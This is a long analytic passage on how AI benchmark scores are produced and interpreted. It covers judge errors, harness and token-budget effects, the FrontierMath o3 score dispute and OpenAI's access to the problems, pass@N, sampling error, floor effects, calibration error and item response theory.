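*Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician went through the collection twice. The researchers edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that an automatic judge couldn't mark fairly, for example because they lacked a figure or required a proof. They then had five leading models answer the remaining 4,181 and marked the answers with both Omni-Judge, a model trained for this benchmark, and OpenAI's more capable GPT-5 mini.

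The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. Excluding faulty problems, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. Sometimes the answers differed only by an unsimplified fraction. In a harder case, the two equivalent answers were n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number, and the sum of the smaller of n + 1 − i and 2i − 1 as i runs from 1 to n.

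Judge errors don't affect all models equally. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 changed substantially depending on the judge, while those of GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking hardly changed. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini was the judge. For all five models, the judges disagreed most on the hardest problems. Judge errors are a particular concern for expert-level benchmarks, where answers tend to be complicated and the judge is often a smaller, cheaper model than the one it is marking.

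If a judge wrongly rejects a share j of right answers, the ceiling falls further, to about (1 − e)(1 − j). If 15% of questions have unsound keys and the judge rejects 3% of right answers, a model that answers every question correctly would score about 82%. A judge can also accept wrong answers, which raises scores, so a model's total may look right even when many individual marks are wrong.

A better judge can't make up for errors in the answer key. One Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only four pairs, but GPT-5 gave a general condition that also covers others, such as (9, 2), where 17 divides 85. Ballon and colleagues confirmed that GPT-5 was right, but the judge, GPT-5 mini, marked the answer wrong because it was told to treat the key as correct. HLE's judge is similarly told not to try to solve the problem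 or argue for a different answer. These instructions stop a judge from replacing a correct key with its own mistake, but they also make it follow the key when the key is wrong.

The 61 problems with missing figures show the same weakness. For 28 of them, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

Comparing judges can also help researchers find faulty questions. Of the 100 disagreements that the mathematicians examined, 14 came from errors in the dataset: 11 wrong or incomplete answers and 3 ambiguous problem statements. A mathematician who had read every problem twice missed all 14, and the three ambiguities became clear only when somebody tried to solve the problems.

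## Running the first evaluation

Even with a sound answer key and a fair judge, a model's score depends on how testers run the model. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI tested o3-mini at the same reasoning setting and got 11%. Both figures can be right, because the two organisations ran the model under different conditions.

### What testers have to decide

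FrontierMath is a convenient example because Epoch AI publishes its full instructions to the model. In the standard test, the model gets one problem, the type of answer it should return and two tools. One tool runs Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time and keeps nothing in memory between runs. The other submits the final answer. The model can reason and run code until it has used 660,000 tokens, and then it must submit in its next message. If it passes 1,000,000 tokens without submitting, it scores zero.

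| Setting | Epoch AI's choice for FrontierMath |
|---|---|
| Model version | A named version at a stated effort level |
| Reasoning budget | 1,000,000 tokens, both read and written |
| Tools and search | Python, but no web search |
| Software around the model | Epoch AI's own, with published code |
| Attempts | One scored submission per problem |
| Prompt | The same for every problem, with advice to plan and to check the answer |
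| Judge | A program that gives one point or none |
| Questions | The unpublished ones, unless stated otherwise |

The token budget matters because a model that runs out of tokens fails even if it was close to an answer. Epoch AI's limit was 100,000 tokens until November 2025, when it raised the limit because models were exceeding it more and more often. GPT-5 scored 25% under the old limit and 29% under the new one. It had run out of tokens on only 3% of the problems, so those can explain at most three of the four extra percentage points. The rest may be luck, or GPT-5 may have worked differently when told in the prompt that it had more tokens.

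Even careful testers can get a setting wrong. In a later experiment, Epoch AI meant to run GPT-5 at high effort but ran it at medium because of a bug in its software.

Some testers set the budget in money. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* allowed each AI system $300 per problem on 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures. A money limit lets testers compare systems that use tokens very differently. Without one, a system may score higher only because more money was spent on it. First Proof (2026) reported that, in an October 2026 test with ten research problems, GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, while ProofCouncil, a system built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888.

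ProofCouncil is a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that controls which tools a model can use, what it remembers between steps and how its work becomes an answer. The harness can affect a score more than the model's effort level does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on a test of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. In a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 98.0% at low effort and 98.6% at maximum effort.

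Effort changed the score by 45 points in one harness and by less than one in the other, so nobody could correct a score from the first harness for effort or memory by adding a fixed number of points. ARC Prize now labels and reports both results. The standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and the other measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

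An evaluation also needs a rule for scoring problems that a model can't complete because of technical failures. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, three of the 48 problems failed to complete after at least ten retries, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. The model solved nine problems, for a score of 19%. It would have scored 20% if Epoch AI had excluded those three, and 25% if it had solved them all. Grok 4 had connection errors on eight problems and scored 2%.

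Keeping the questions off the internet isn't enough to keep them private, because testing a company's model sends them to the company's servers. Epoch AI therefore ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through another host, Fireworks. So many requests failed there that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems instead, which made the score less precise.

### The o3 and o3-mini scores

When OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, Mark Chen, a research executive at the company, said that every model then available scored under 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 scored over 25% internally "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted by BusinessGhana. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering.

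The announcement compared different models under different settings. The scores of about 2% came from Epoch AI's preliminary tests, which used different software from its later tests, and the 25% came from OpenAI's own tests. So some of the jump came from the new model and some from the way OpenAI ran it.

On 31 January 2025, OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini and reported that, at high effort and with a Python tool, it solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt, and over 28% of what was then its hardest tier. OpenAI called these figures provisional. o3-mini scored 11% at high effort when Epoch AI tested it. OpenAI released o3 in April, and Epoch AI published its results on 18 April, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). The public model scored about 10%. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure for o3, which matches Epoch AI's result, according to Dataconomy.

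One explanation is that the public o3 wasn't the model OpenAI had tested in December. ARC Prize had tested the December version on its own puzzles and found the released model significantly worse, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use. This explanation fits o3 well but is less convincing for o3-mini, because OpenAI reported the 32% in the same post that announced the model's release.

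The other possible explanations are the three differences Epoch AI has warned about: the harness, the computing power and the set of problems. There is some evidence that computing power mattered. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI saw records of o3-mini's reasoning from the high-scoring run and described them as extremely long. The model used the extra length to challenge its earlier reasoning and catch errors. Glazer was fairly sure that no public user could get that performance from o3-mini.

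The different problem sets can't explain the whole gap. Epoch AI thought OpenAI might have used an early version of FrontierMath with 180 problems, whereas its own test had 290. A score of 32% on 180 problems is about 58 right answers. If the 290 problems included all 180 and o3-mini had failed the other 110, it would still have scored 20%, well above the 11% that Epoch AI measured. The same calculation for o3 gives about 16%, compared with a measured 10%. These assumptions are extreme, so the real effect of the different problems was probably much smaller.

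OpenAI didn't publish its harness or its token limit, so outsiders can't tell how much each remaining cause contributed to the rest of the gap. The 11% was more useful for deciding whether to use o3-mini, but the 32% was at least as useful for predicting what models would soon do, since later public models reached it.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

Many people first heard about o3's score on FrontierMath without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The first version of the paper, from November 2024, didn't mention OpenAI. According to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI on the day the company announced o3.

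In January 2025, an Epoch AI contractor published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. The contractor complained that mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and kept their problems off online editing tools to prevent leaks, but many didn't know OpenAI was funding the work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized (Fortune, 2025). He said the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

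Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI would hold back. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it couldn't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch AI also acknowledged that the agreement had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

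OpenAI could have trained o3 on the answers, though Besiroglu said the company had verbally agreed not to. Glazer believed the 25% score was legitimate but wrote that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until they had tested the model on held-out problems, which they were still preparing.

Critics on LessWrong were more concerned about a use that the verbal agreement might not cover. A company can run a benchmark on dozens of experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. This tunes its models to the benchmark even though no answers enter the training data, and its competitors can't do the same. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. One commenter also thought the advantage was small, since OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write similar problems. That is probably true, but a score is weaker evidence if the developer could consult the benchmark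 during development.

Epoch AI later compared how OpenAI's models did on problems OpenAI had solutions to and on problems it didn't, and reported the results in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
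| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If access had helped, the models should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. They did much worse on those problems in Tier 4. They did better on them in Tiers 1 to 3, but by a margin small enough to be chance. Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result. Overfitting here would mean doing better on the problems OpenAI had seen than on new ones.

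That is a fair reading, though the Tier 4 figures also suggest that the held-out problems were easier, which could hide a modest benefit from access. Comparing the scores of Google or Anthropic models on the same two groups of problems would show how much easier the held-out ones were. The tests were also run on later models, so they can't show how o3 got its 25% in 2024.

The public o3's low score is weak evidence against memorisation. Epoch AI tested it mostly on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and a model that had memorised many answers should have been able to repeat them in any harness. But the original 25% came from a different model, so that score remains unverified.

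### One attempt, or solved at least once

Testers can also raise a score by giving a model several attempts and counting a problem as solved if any attempt is right. Researchers call this pass@N, where N is the number of attempts. If a model's solve probability on a problem is p and the attempts are independent, it solves the problem at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

and pass@N is the average of this over all the problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) measured it by running GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3 a total of 32 times.

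| Attempts | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

GPT-5's 29% score came mostly from problems it could solve reliably. If it had had a 29% chance on every problem, two attempts would have solved half of them and 32 attempts practically all. A second attempt actually added 5.4 points, which is the average of p(1 − p), the chance of failing a problem once and then solving it. Dividing that by 29% gives the chance that GPT-5 would fail a problem it had solved on another attempt. This was about 18%, so it solved such problems again about 82% of the time.

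Each doubling of the number of attempts helped less than the one before, so Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would not get past 50% however many attempts it had. As a check, it picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. This rules out GPT-5 solving many of the remaining problems with a little more luck, but it could still have had a very small chance on each. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem once in 1,024 attempts on average. With ten such problems, all 1,000 attempts would fail 38% of the time.

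Epoch AI then combined these runs with 95 others, from several models and companies. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that nothing else had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only system that could search the web.

Epoch AI extrapolated from the shrinking gains to estimate how far this could go. More runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might add a combined seven points, and more runs of all the other models perhaps six. That brought the total to 70%, which Epoch AI meant as a generous upper limit because it assumed that the new solutions wouldn't overlap. One could therefore report the state of the art as 29% (the best single run), 57% or nearly 70%, with some justification for each.

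Only the 29% measures what a user would get by asking once. Pass@N requires somebody who already knows the answer to pick out the right attempt. Majority voting runs the model many times and submits the most common answer, so nobody needs to know the answer in advance. OpenAI's release post for o3-mini shows majority-vote results on a school mathematics contest, with 64 samples per question. Such a score is legitimate as long as the report gives the number of samples, because a user could get the same result by paying for 64 attempts.

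Pass@N is more useful for predicting progress, because a problem that some model has solved once is a good candidate for the next model to solve reliably. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro set a record on Tier 4 by solving 15 of the 48 problems, up from nine. Earlier models had already solved 11 of those 15.

The 70% limit applied only to the models of October 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 in a single run. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the harder Tier 4. Epoch AI had by then corrected or removed that tier's faulty problems.

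### How much of a score is chance

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked, and a different selection would have given a different score. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the usual estimate of this uncertainty is the standard error,

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A model's measured score will usually be within two standard errors of its true score, the average it would get over a very large supply of similar questions. If a model scores 8% on HLE's 2,500 public questions, the standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92/2,500), or 0.54 percentage points, so the true score is probably within about one point of 8%.

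Suppose a model solves 3 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, which is 6.25%. The standard error is 3.5 points, and subtracting two standard errors gives a score below zero because the formula works badly with so few right answers. An exact calculation finds the range of true scores that could plausibly produce three successes. A model with a true score of 17% would solve three or fewer about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true score of 1.3% would solve three or more about as often. The result is compatible with a true score anywhere from roughly 1% to 17%.

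GPT-5 Pro's results on Tier 4 were less stable than its scores make them look. It scored 13% in each of two runs, solving six problems each time, but only four of those problems were the same in both runs. Epoch AI reported that this score beat Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's by one problem, and that the lead wasn't statistically significant.

Chance can't explain the differences between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3 and o3-mini. If OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290, the gap is about four standard errors for o3 and more than five for o3-mini.

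Running the same questions again reduces only part of the uncertainty. GPT-5's repeated runs give an estimated standard error of √(0.054/290), or 1.4 points, on the same 290 problems. The ordinary standard error is 2.7 points because it also includes the variation from selecting different problems. More runs would shrink the 1.4 towards zero but leave most of the 2.7. This matters for small benchmarks such as the physics test listed in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, where five runs produce 200 results on the same 40 questions.

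### What a release report should state

Artificial Analysis publishes the number of questions, the number of runs, the marking method, whether models have tools and whether the questions are private, all in one table. A full report of a release score would include:

- the exact model version, the date of the test and whether the public can use that version
- the reasoning setting, the token or money limit, the average cost per question and how often the model hit the limit
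- the tools the model had, especially code and web search
- the harness and the full prompt, preferably with the code
- the number of attempts per question and how the testers chose the answer that counted
- the judge, with its instructions and its measured error rate
- the version of the benchmark, the number of questions and the score at each level of difficulty
- who paid for the benchmark and which developers have seen its questions or answers, with a separate score for held-out questions
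- the number of questions that failed for technical reasons and how the testers counted them
- the standard error, or an exact range when there are only a few right answers

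## Interpreting the first scores

HLE's first published scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini. Phan and colleagues also reported each model's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | 73 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | 82 |
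| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | 87 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini can't process images, so their scores cover just the text-only questions. This hardly affects the comparison, because leaving out the image questions changes the other six scores by at most 0.4 points.

Phan and colleagues caution that the accuracy scores are low partly by design, since the organisers tried to remove questions that existing models could answer. They also caution that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress, because models sometimes get an answer right by luck.

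Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a screened dataset's difficulty with the models that screened it. Four of the eight models in HLE's score table had helped screen its questions.

### Low scores on other benchmarks

In October 2025, the organisations behind HLE released the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test of whether AI agents can do freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 240 projects, which include animations, building plans and video games. Most came from freelancers who sold samples of their past work. An agent succeeds if human evaluators judge that its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

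A year later, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which covers eleven fields the firm considers especially valuable, including chip design, law and biology. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12%.

| Benchmark | Best release score | Model screening | Human results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (2023) | 39% | None; people's answers decided which questions stayed | Specialists 65%, non-specialists 34% |
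| FrontierMath (2024) | Under 2% | None mentioned in the announcement | None at release; teams averaged 19% on 23 problems in 2025 |
| HLE (2025) | 13.4% | Four to six models tried every question | None |
| RLI (2025) | 2.5% | Some categories of work left out, but no single projects | A professional completed every project |
| GDPx (2026) | 12% | Low model success seems to have been a goal | None given with the results |

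GPT-4o's score on HLE, Manus's score on RLI and the best score on FrontierMath are all about 2% or 3%, but they mean different things. GPT-4o got 2.7% on questions that stayed in HLE because it and other models had failed them. It would presumably have done better on all the questions contributors submitted. Mazeika and colleagues never dropped a project because a model could do it, so Manus's score is closer to a typical success rate for projects of this kind.

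The Remote Labor Index left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. Manus, an AI agent, scored 2.5% on the projects that remained. If the excluded work had made up a tenth of the benchmark and Manus had completed all of it, its score would have been about 12%. The 2.5% is therefore not an estimate of how much remote work an agent could do.

We know that the RLI projects are possible because a professional completed each one, in a median time of 11.5 hours. For an HLE question, we usually have only the contributor's word and a short review. GPT-4's 39% on GPQA is much higher than the first scores on the other benchmarks, partly because a guesser would get 25%. After the usual correction for guessing, GPT-4's score falls to about 19%, compared with roughly 12% for non-specialists and 53% for specialists. GPQA is the only one of these benchmarks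 whose first score could be compared with both groups.

GDPx's top score of 12% is harder to interpret. Kan and colleagues discuss making tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time. If they chose GDPx's tasks to meet that target, the score mainly shows that they met it.

### Possible reasons for a low score

A model may score low because it lacks the ability, because screening selected questions it fails, because the answer key is wrong, or because the test settings limit its performance. Several of these can be true at once, but different evidence supports each.

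| Reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Missing ability | The score stays low with a corrected key and generous settings, while a better model solves the same questions |
| Screening | The same models do much better on unscreened questions, or equally capable models that took no part in screening score higher |
| Wrong keys | The score rises when specialists correct the key |
| Restrictive settings | The score rises with a larger budget, more tools or a different harness |

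Unlike the other reasons, screening explains why a benchmark contains so many questions that a model fails, not why the model fails a particular one. A model that can answer almost none of a benchmark's questions may therefore still be able to answer many similar ones that the benchmark's makers removed.

### Testing the explanations on HLE

Wrong answer keys are the easiest explanation to check. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of HLE's answers. Even if GPT-4o had solved half of those questions with corrected keys, a generous assumption for a model that scored 2.7%, it would have scored only about 10%. Wrong keys therefore can't explain most of its failures.

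The settings are harder to rule out, because nobody seems to have rerun all the release models with code, search and larger budgets. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the *Nature* version of the paper, has some indirect evidence from six later reasoning models. When their answers are grouped by length, accuracy rises by a similar amount with each doubling in length, up to about 16,000 tokens, and falls beyond that.

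The paper concludes that a larger reasoning budget isn't always better. But models tend to write more on questions that are hard for them, so the longest answers may be less accurate because the questions are harder. To measure the effect of the budget, researchers would have to give one model the same questions under different limits. Claude Fable 5.2's scores at different effort levels come closer to such a test, and the highest level did help.

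Later models provide a better test of GPT-4o's ability. On the leaderboard that accompanies Phan and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o has 2.7% and the top model has 54.8%, with the same questions, answer key and judge. Even if the top model solved everything GPT-4o did, it also solved another 52% of the questions. The keys to those questions are probably right, and a model can answer them under these test conditions, so GPT-4o must have lacked some knowledge or skill that the later model has. (The questions have been public since early 2025, so the later model may have learned some of the answers during training.)

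GPT-4o failed 97% of the benchmark, and we can now roughly divide up those failures. Missing ability explains at least 52 percentage points, minus any answers the later model had memorised. Disputed answers may explain up to 15 points. The remaining 30 or so come from questions that neither model solved and whose answer keys may well be correct.

To measure the effect of screening, we would need the models' results on the questions that it removed. HLE's organisers haven't published these, but we can use their totals to roughly estimate the models' minimum average accuracy during screening. About 57,000 of the 70,000 attempts failed the screening, and each of these must have received at least one right answer. With at most six models per attempt, the models gave no more than 420,000 answers, so at least about 13.6% of their answers were right.

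The models' true average before screening was probably higher, because several models often solve the same question. If three of the six models had solved a typical rejected question, the average would have been about 41%. The four screening models in HLE's release table averaged 4.8% on the final text-only questions. Contributors sometimes submitted several versions of one question, so the 70,000 submissions weren't all separate questions. Still, screening seems to have cut the models' average score by about two thirds or more.

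So GPT-4o really couldn't answer most of the questions in HLE, but its score of 2.7% greatly understates how well it did on the questions that experts submitted.

### The same checks on RLI and GDPx

On RLI, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it controlled a computer with a mouse and keyboard. Those are only four projects and two, so the difference could be luck. A lack of money doesn't seem to have caused the low scores, since the agents spent an average of $2.34 per project and all of them stopped before reaching $30.

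RLI has no answer key that could contain errors, but its evaluators could still make mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success and a random sample of 50 comparisons, and they found no good work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. Finding no such errors in a sample of 50 is still compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%. At that rate, Manus's true score would be about 8%, more than three times the reported one. The most likely error rate is much lower, but when scores are this close to zero, even rare marking errors can change them considerably.

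On GDPx, safety classifiers sometimes block a model from doing a task. Kan and colleagues say this lowered the overall scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they also published a ranking without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields affected. A blocked answer shows what customers can get from the model, but not whether the model could do the task.

Nearly every model scored exactly zero on GDPx's finance and legal tasks. Kan and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' difficulty, but unclear instructions or overly strict marking would produce the same result. Their explanation would be much more convincing if finance and legal professionals who hadn't written the tasks could pass them.

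### Why scores near zero can't rank models

When scores are close to zero, a benchmark has trouble distinguishing models, just as it does near the ceiling. This is called a floor effect. The full ranking on RLI depends on very few projects:

| Agent | Success rate | Projects completed | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | 441 |
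| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | 411 |

Manus completed six projects, three times as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed two. If the two were equally good and never succeeded on the same project, their eight successes would still split at least this unevenly by chance about 29% of the time.

HLE's 2,500 questions make smaller differences detectable. According to *Nature*, GPT-4o's accuracy was 2.7%, plus or minus 0.6 points, and o1's was 8.0%, plus or minus 1.1, so that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But even a reliable difference between scores near zero may have little to do with expert knowledge. A model that always chose a tempting wrong option on HLE's multiple-choice questions could gain nearly five points by choosing letters at random instead, which is more than the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

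A low score also doesn't show how far a model is from success. On the 50-step questions, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time would score almost exactly zero, and one that does so 90% of the time would score 0.5%. The scores would be nearly the same, although the second model makes half as many mistakes. Halving the mistakes again, so that the model gets each step right 95% of the time, would raise the score to 8%.

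Even a score of zero is an imprecise estimate of a model's true success rate. A model that fails all 30 tasks in a field could still have a true rate as high as about 10%, because a model with that rate would fail all 30 roughly 4% of the time.

Scores on a hard benchmark can rise quickly from near zero. The first score on FrontierMath was 2%, and six weeks after the benchmark's release, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25%. In its *2024 Impact Report*, Epoch AI says that the leading mathematicians it interviewed expected AI to need several years to solve the hardest part of the benchmark. They weren't necessarily wrong, because o3 could reach 25% without solving many of the hardest problems, and OpenAI had used its own test settings. But the first score gave readers little reason to believe that every part of FrontierMath would take AI years to solve.

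To separate agents that fail nearly everything, Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare pairs of agents and say which one's work was closer to completing the project. They turned these judgments into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If one agent's rating is d points higher than another's, its odds of winning a comparison are

10^(d/400) to 1

Manus leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 98 points, so we would expect evaluators to prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time. ChatGPT agent comes third on this measure, although it completed fewer projects than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

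The ratings are better for ranking agents because they use every comparison, including those where both agents failed. They are less useful for judging how close an agent is to success. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. A one-minute video might have won a comparison against it, but the client would have rejected that too. The comparisons are also less consistent. Evaluators agreed 94% of the time on whether an agent had succeeded, but only 57% of the time on which of two agents had done better. Random answers to the second question would agree 33% of the time.

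### Confidence calibration error

HLE's calibration error compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers that have similar stated confidence. If a group has average confidence c, accuracy a and a share w of all the answers, the error is

√(sum of w(a − c)² over all groups)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets six right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
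|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 4 | 5% | 85 points |
| 30% | 20 | 2 | 10% | 20 points |

The calibration error is √(0.8 × 85² + 0.2 × 20²), or about 77 points. Squaring the gaps gives the larger one more weight, so the result is higher than the average gap of 72.

The models tested at HLE's release had calibration errors ranging from 73 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 89 for GPT-4o. When a model gets almost everything wrong, its calibration error is close to its typical stated confidence. For example, if GPT-4o had stated the same confidence on every question, that confidence would have been about 92%.

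These errors may be slightly too high because the judge recorded 100% confidence whenever a response didn't give a figure. For example, if a model's error would otherwise be 70 points, but it leaves out its confidence on a tenth of the questions and gets all of those wrong, its error would rise to about 74.

Screening could have a larger effect. A hypothetical model is perfectly calibrated on 1,000 submitted questions. It is 90% confident on 500 of them and gets 450 right, 50% confident on 300 and gets 150 right, and 10% confident on 200 and gets 20 right. Screening then removes the 620 questions it answered correctly. If the model gives the same answers and confidence on the remaining 380, its accuracy is zero and its calibration error is 46 points. Screening would thus make a well-calibrated model look badly overconfident.

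The effect depends on whether the model repeats its mistakes. If it had failed the surviving questions only through bad luck, it would get 90% of its 90%-confidence questions right on the next attempt, and its calibration error would still be zero. Real models fall somewhere between this case and one in which the model repeats every mistake.

HLE's results suggest that screening explains only part of the high calibration error. The four screening models in the release table had an average calibration error of 86 points, and the other four averaged about 81. This small gap may understate the effect of screening, because models often share misconceptions, and Grok 2 may also miss a question that GPT-4o missed. But on the current leaderboard, two models with nearly the same accuracy on the same questions, 46.5% and 46.4%, have calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. That difference must come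 mostly from how they report confidence.

Phan and colleagues originally called the high calibration errors strong evidence of "confabulation/hallucination" in all the models they measured. The corresponding passages in the *Nature* version don't mention hallucination. The models gave many wrong answers with great confidence, but screening had favored questions that models got wrong, so HLE can't show how often they would do this on ordinary questions. Researchers could find out how much screening contributed to the calibration errors by recording the models' confidence on the rejected questions too.

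### How makers and journalists described the scores

Phan and colleagues wrote that HLE's results highlight a "significant gap" between models and the expert human frontier. There probably was a large gap in early 2025, but HLE didn't measure it, because no experts took the test and the questions had been screened only against models. Phan and colleagues were more careful about the future. They wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, so they clearly didn't think a low score meant slow progress.

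Besiroglu and colleagues said FrontierMath revealed a gap between AI and the "collective prowess of the mathematics community". The word "collective" makes this easier to defend, since at least one mathematician had presumably solved each problem, but it also makes the comparison demanding for a single model. In the later competition, all eight human teams combined solved only 35% of the problems.

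News reports mostly repeated the score. PC Gamer's *A new math benchmark just dropped* said in its headline that leading models could solve "less than 2%" of the problems, and added "oh dear". The number was right, but the headline didn't mention that the problems were meant to take experts hours or days. The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence* gave a better idea of what the score meant by noting that the same models scored above 90% on earlier mathematics tests.

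Mazeika and colleagues concluded from RLI that most economically valuable remote work was "far beyond" the agents' capabilities. The results show that agents in 2025 rarely produced work a client would accept on these projects, but they are weaker evidence for the word "far". Nearly 18% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete. Some of these failures may have needed only a better final check, while other failures, such as childlike drawings, probably reflected a more serious lack of skill.

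Kan and colleagues treat the low score as a sign of quality, calling GDPx a "true frontier-level benchmark" because the best model gets just 12%. But they complain that many popular benchmarks include unfair tasks, which produce low scores too.

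## Placing questions and models on one scale

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for putting questions and test-takers on one scale. It gives each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability, and the difference between the two determines the chance of a right answer. *Lost in Benchmarks* (2025) traces the theory to work by Lord, Novick and Birnbaum in 1968. Exam designers use it to compare students who took different exams, and AI researchers face a similar problem when models are tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA and GPT-4o scored 2.7% on HLE, but we can't tell from those scores which model is better or how much harder HLE is.

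### The curve for a single question

The usual formula for a model's solve probability on a question is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its slope. If ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the model has a 50% chance. A question's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a model is as likely to succeed as to fail, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model one unit below succeeds 27% of the time. METR's time horizons come from a similar curve, with human time in place of b.

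The slope determines how sharply a question separates models. With a slope of 3, the same two models would succeed 95% and 5% of the time. With a slope of 0.3, they would succeed 57% and 43% of the time, so a right answer would be only weak evidence of which model is better.

For multiple-choice questions, researchers usually start the curve at the chance level instead of zero. Some also give every question the same slope, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate.

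### Estimating difficulty from a table of results

Researchers can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so they estimate them from a table of each model's right and wrong answers. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that would make those results most likely. It has to estimate them together, because a failure by a strong model is better evidence that a question is hard than a failure by a weak one.

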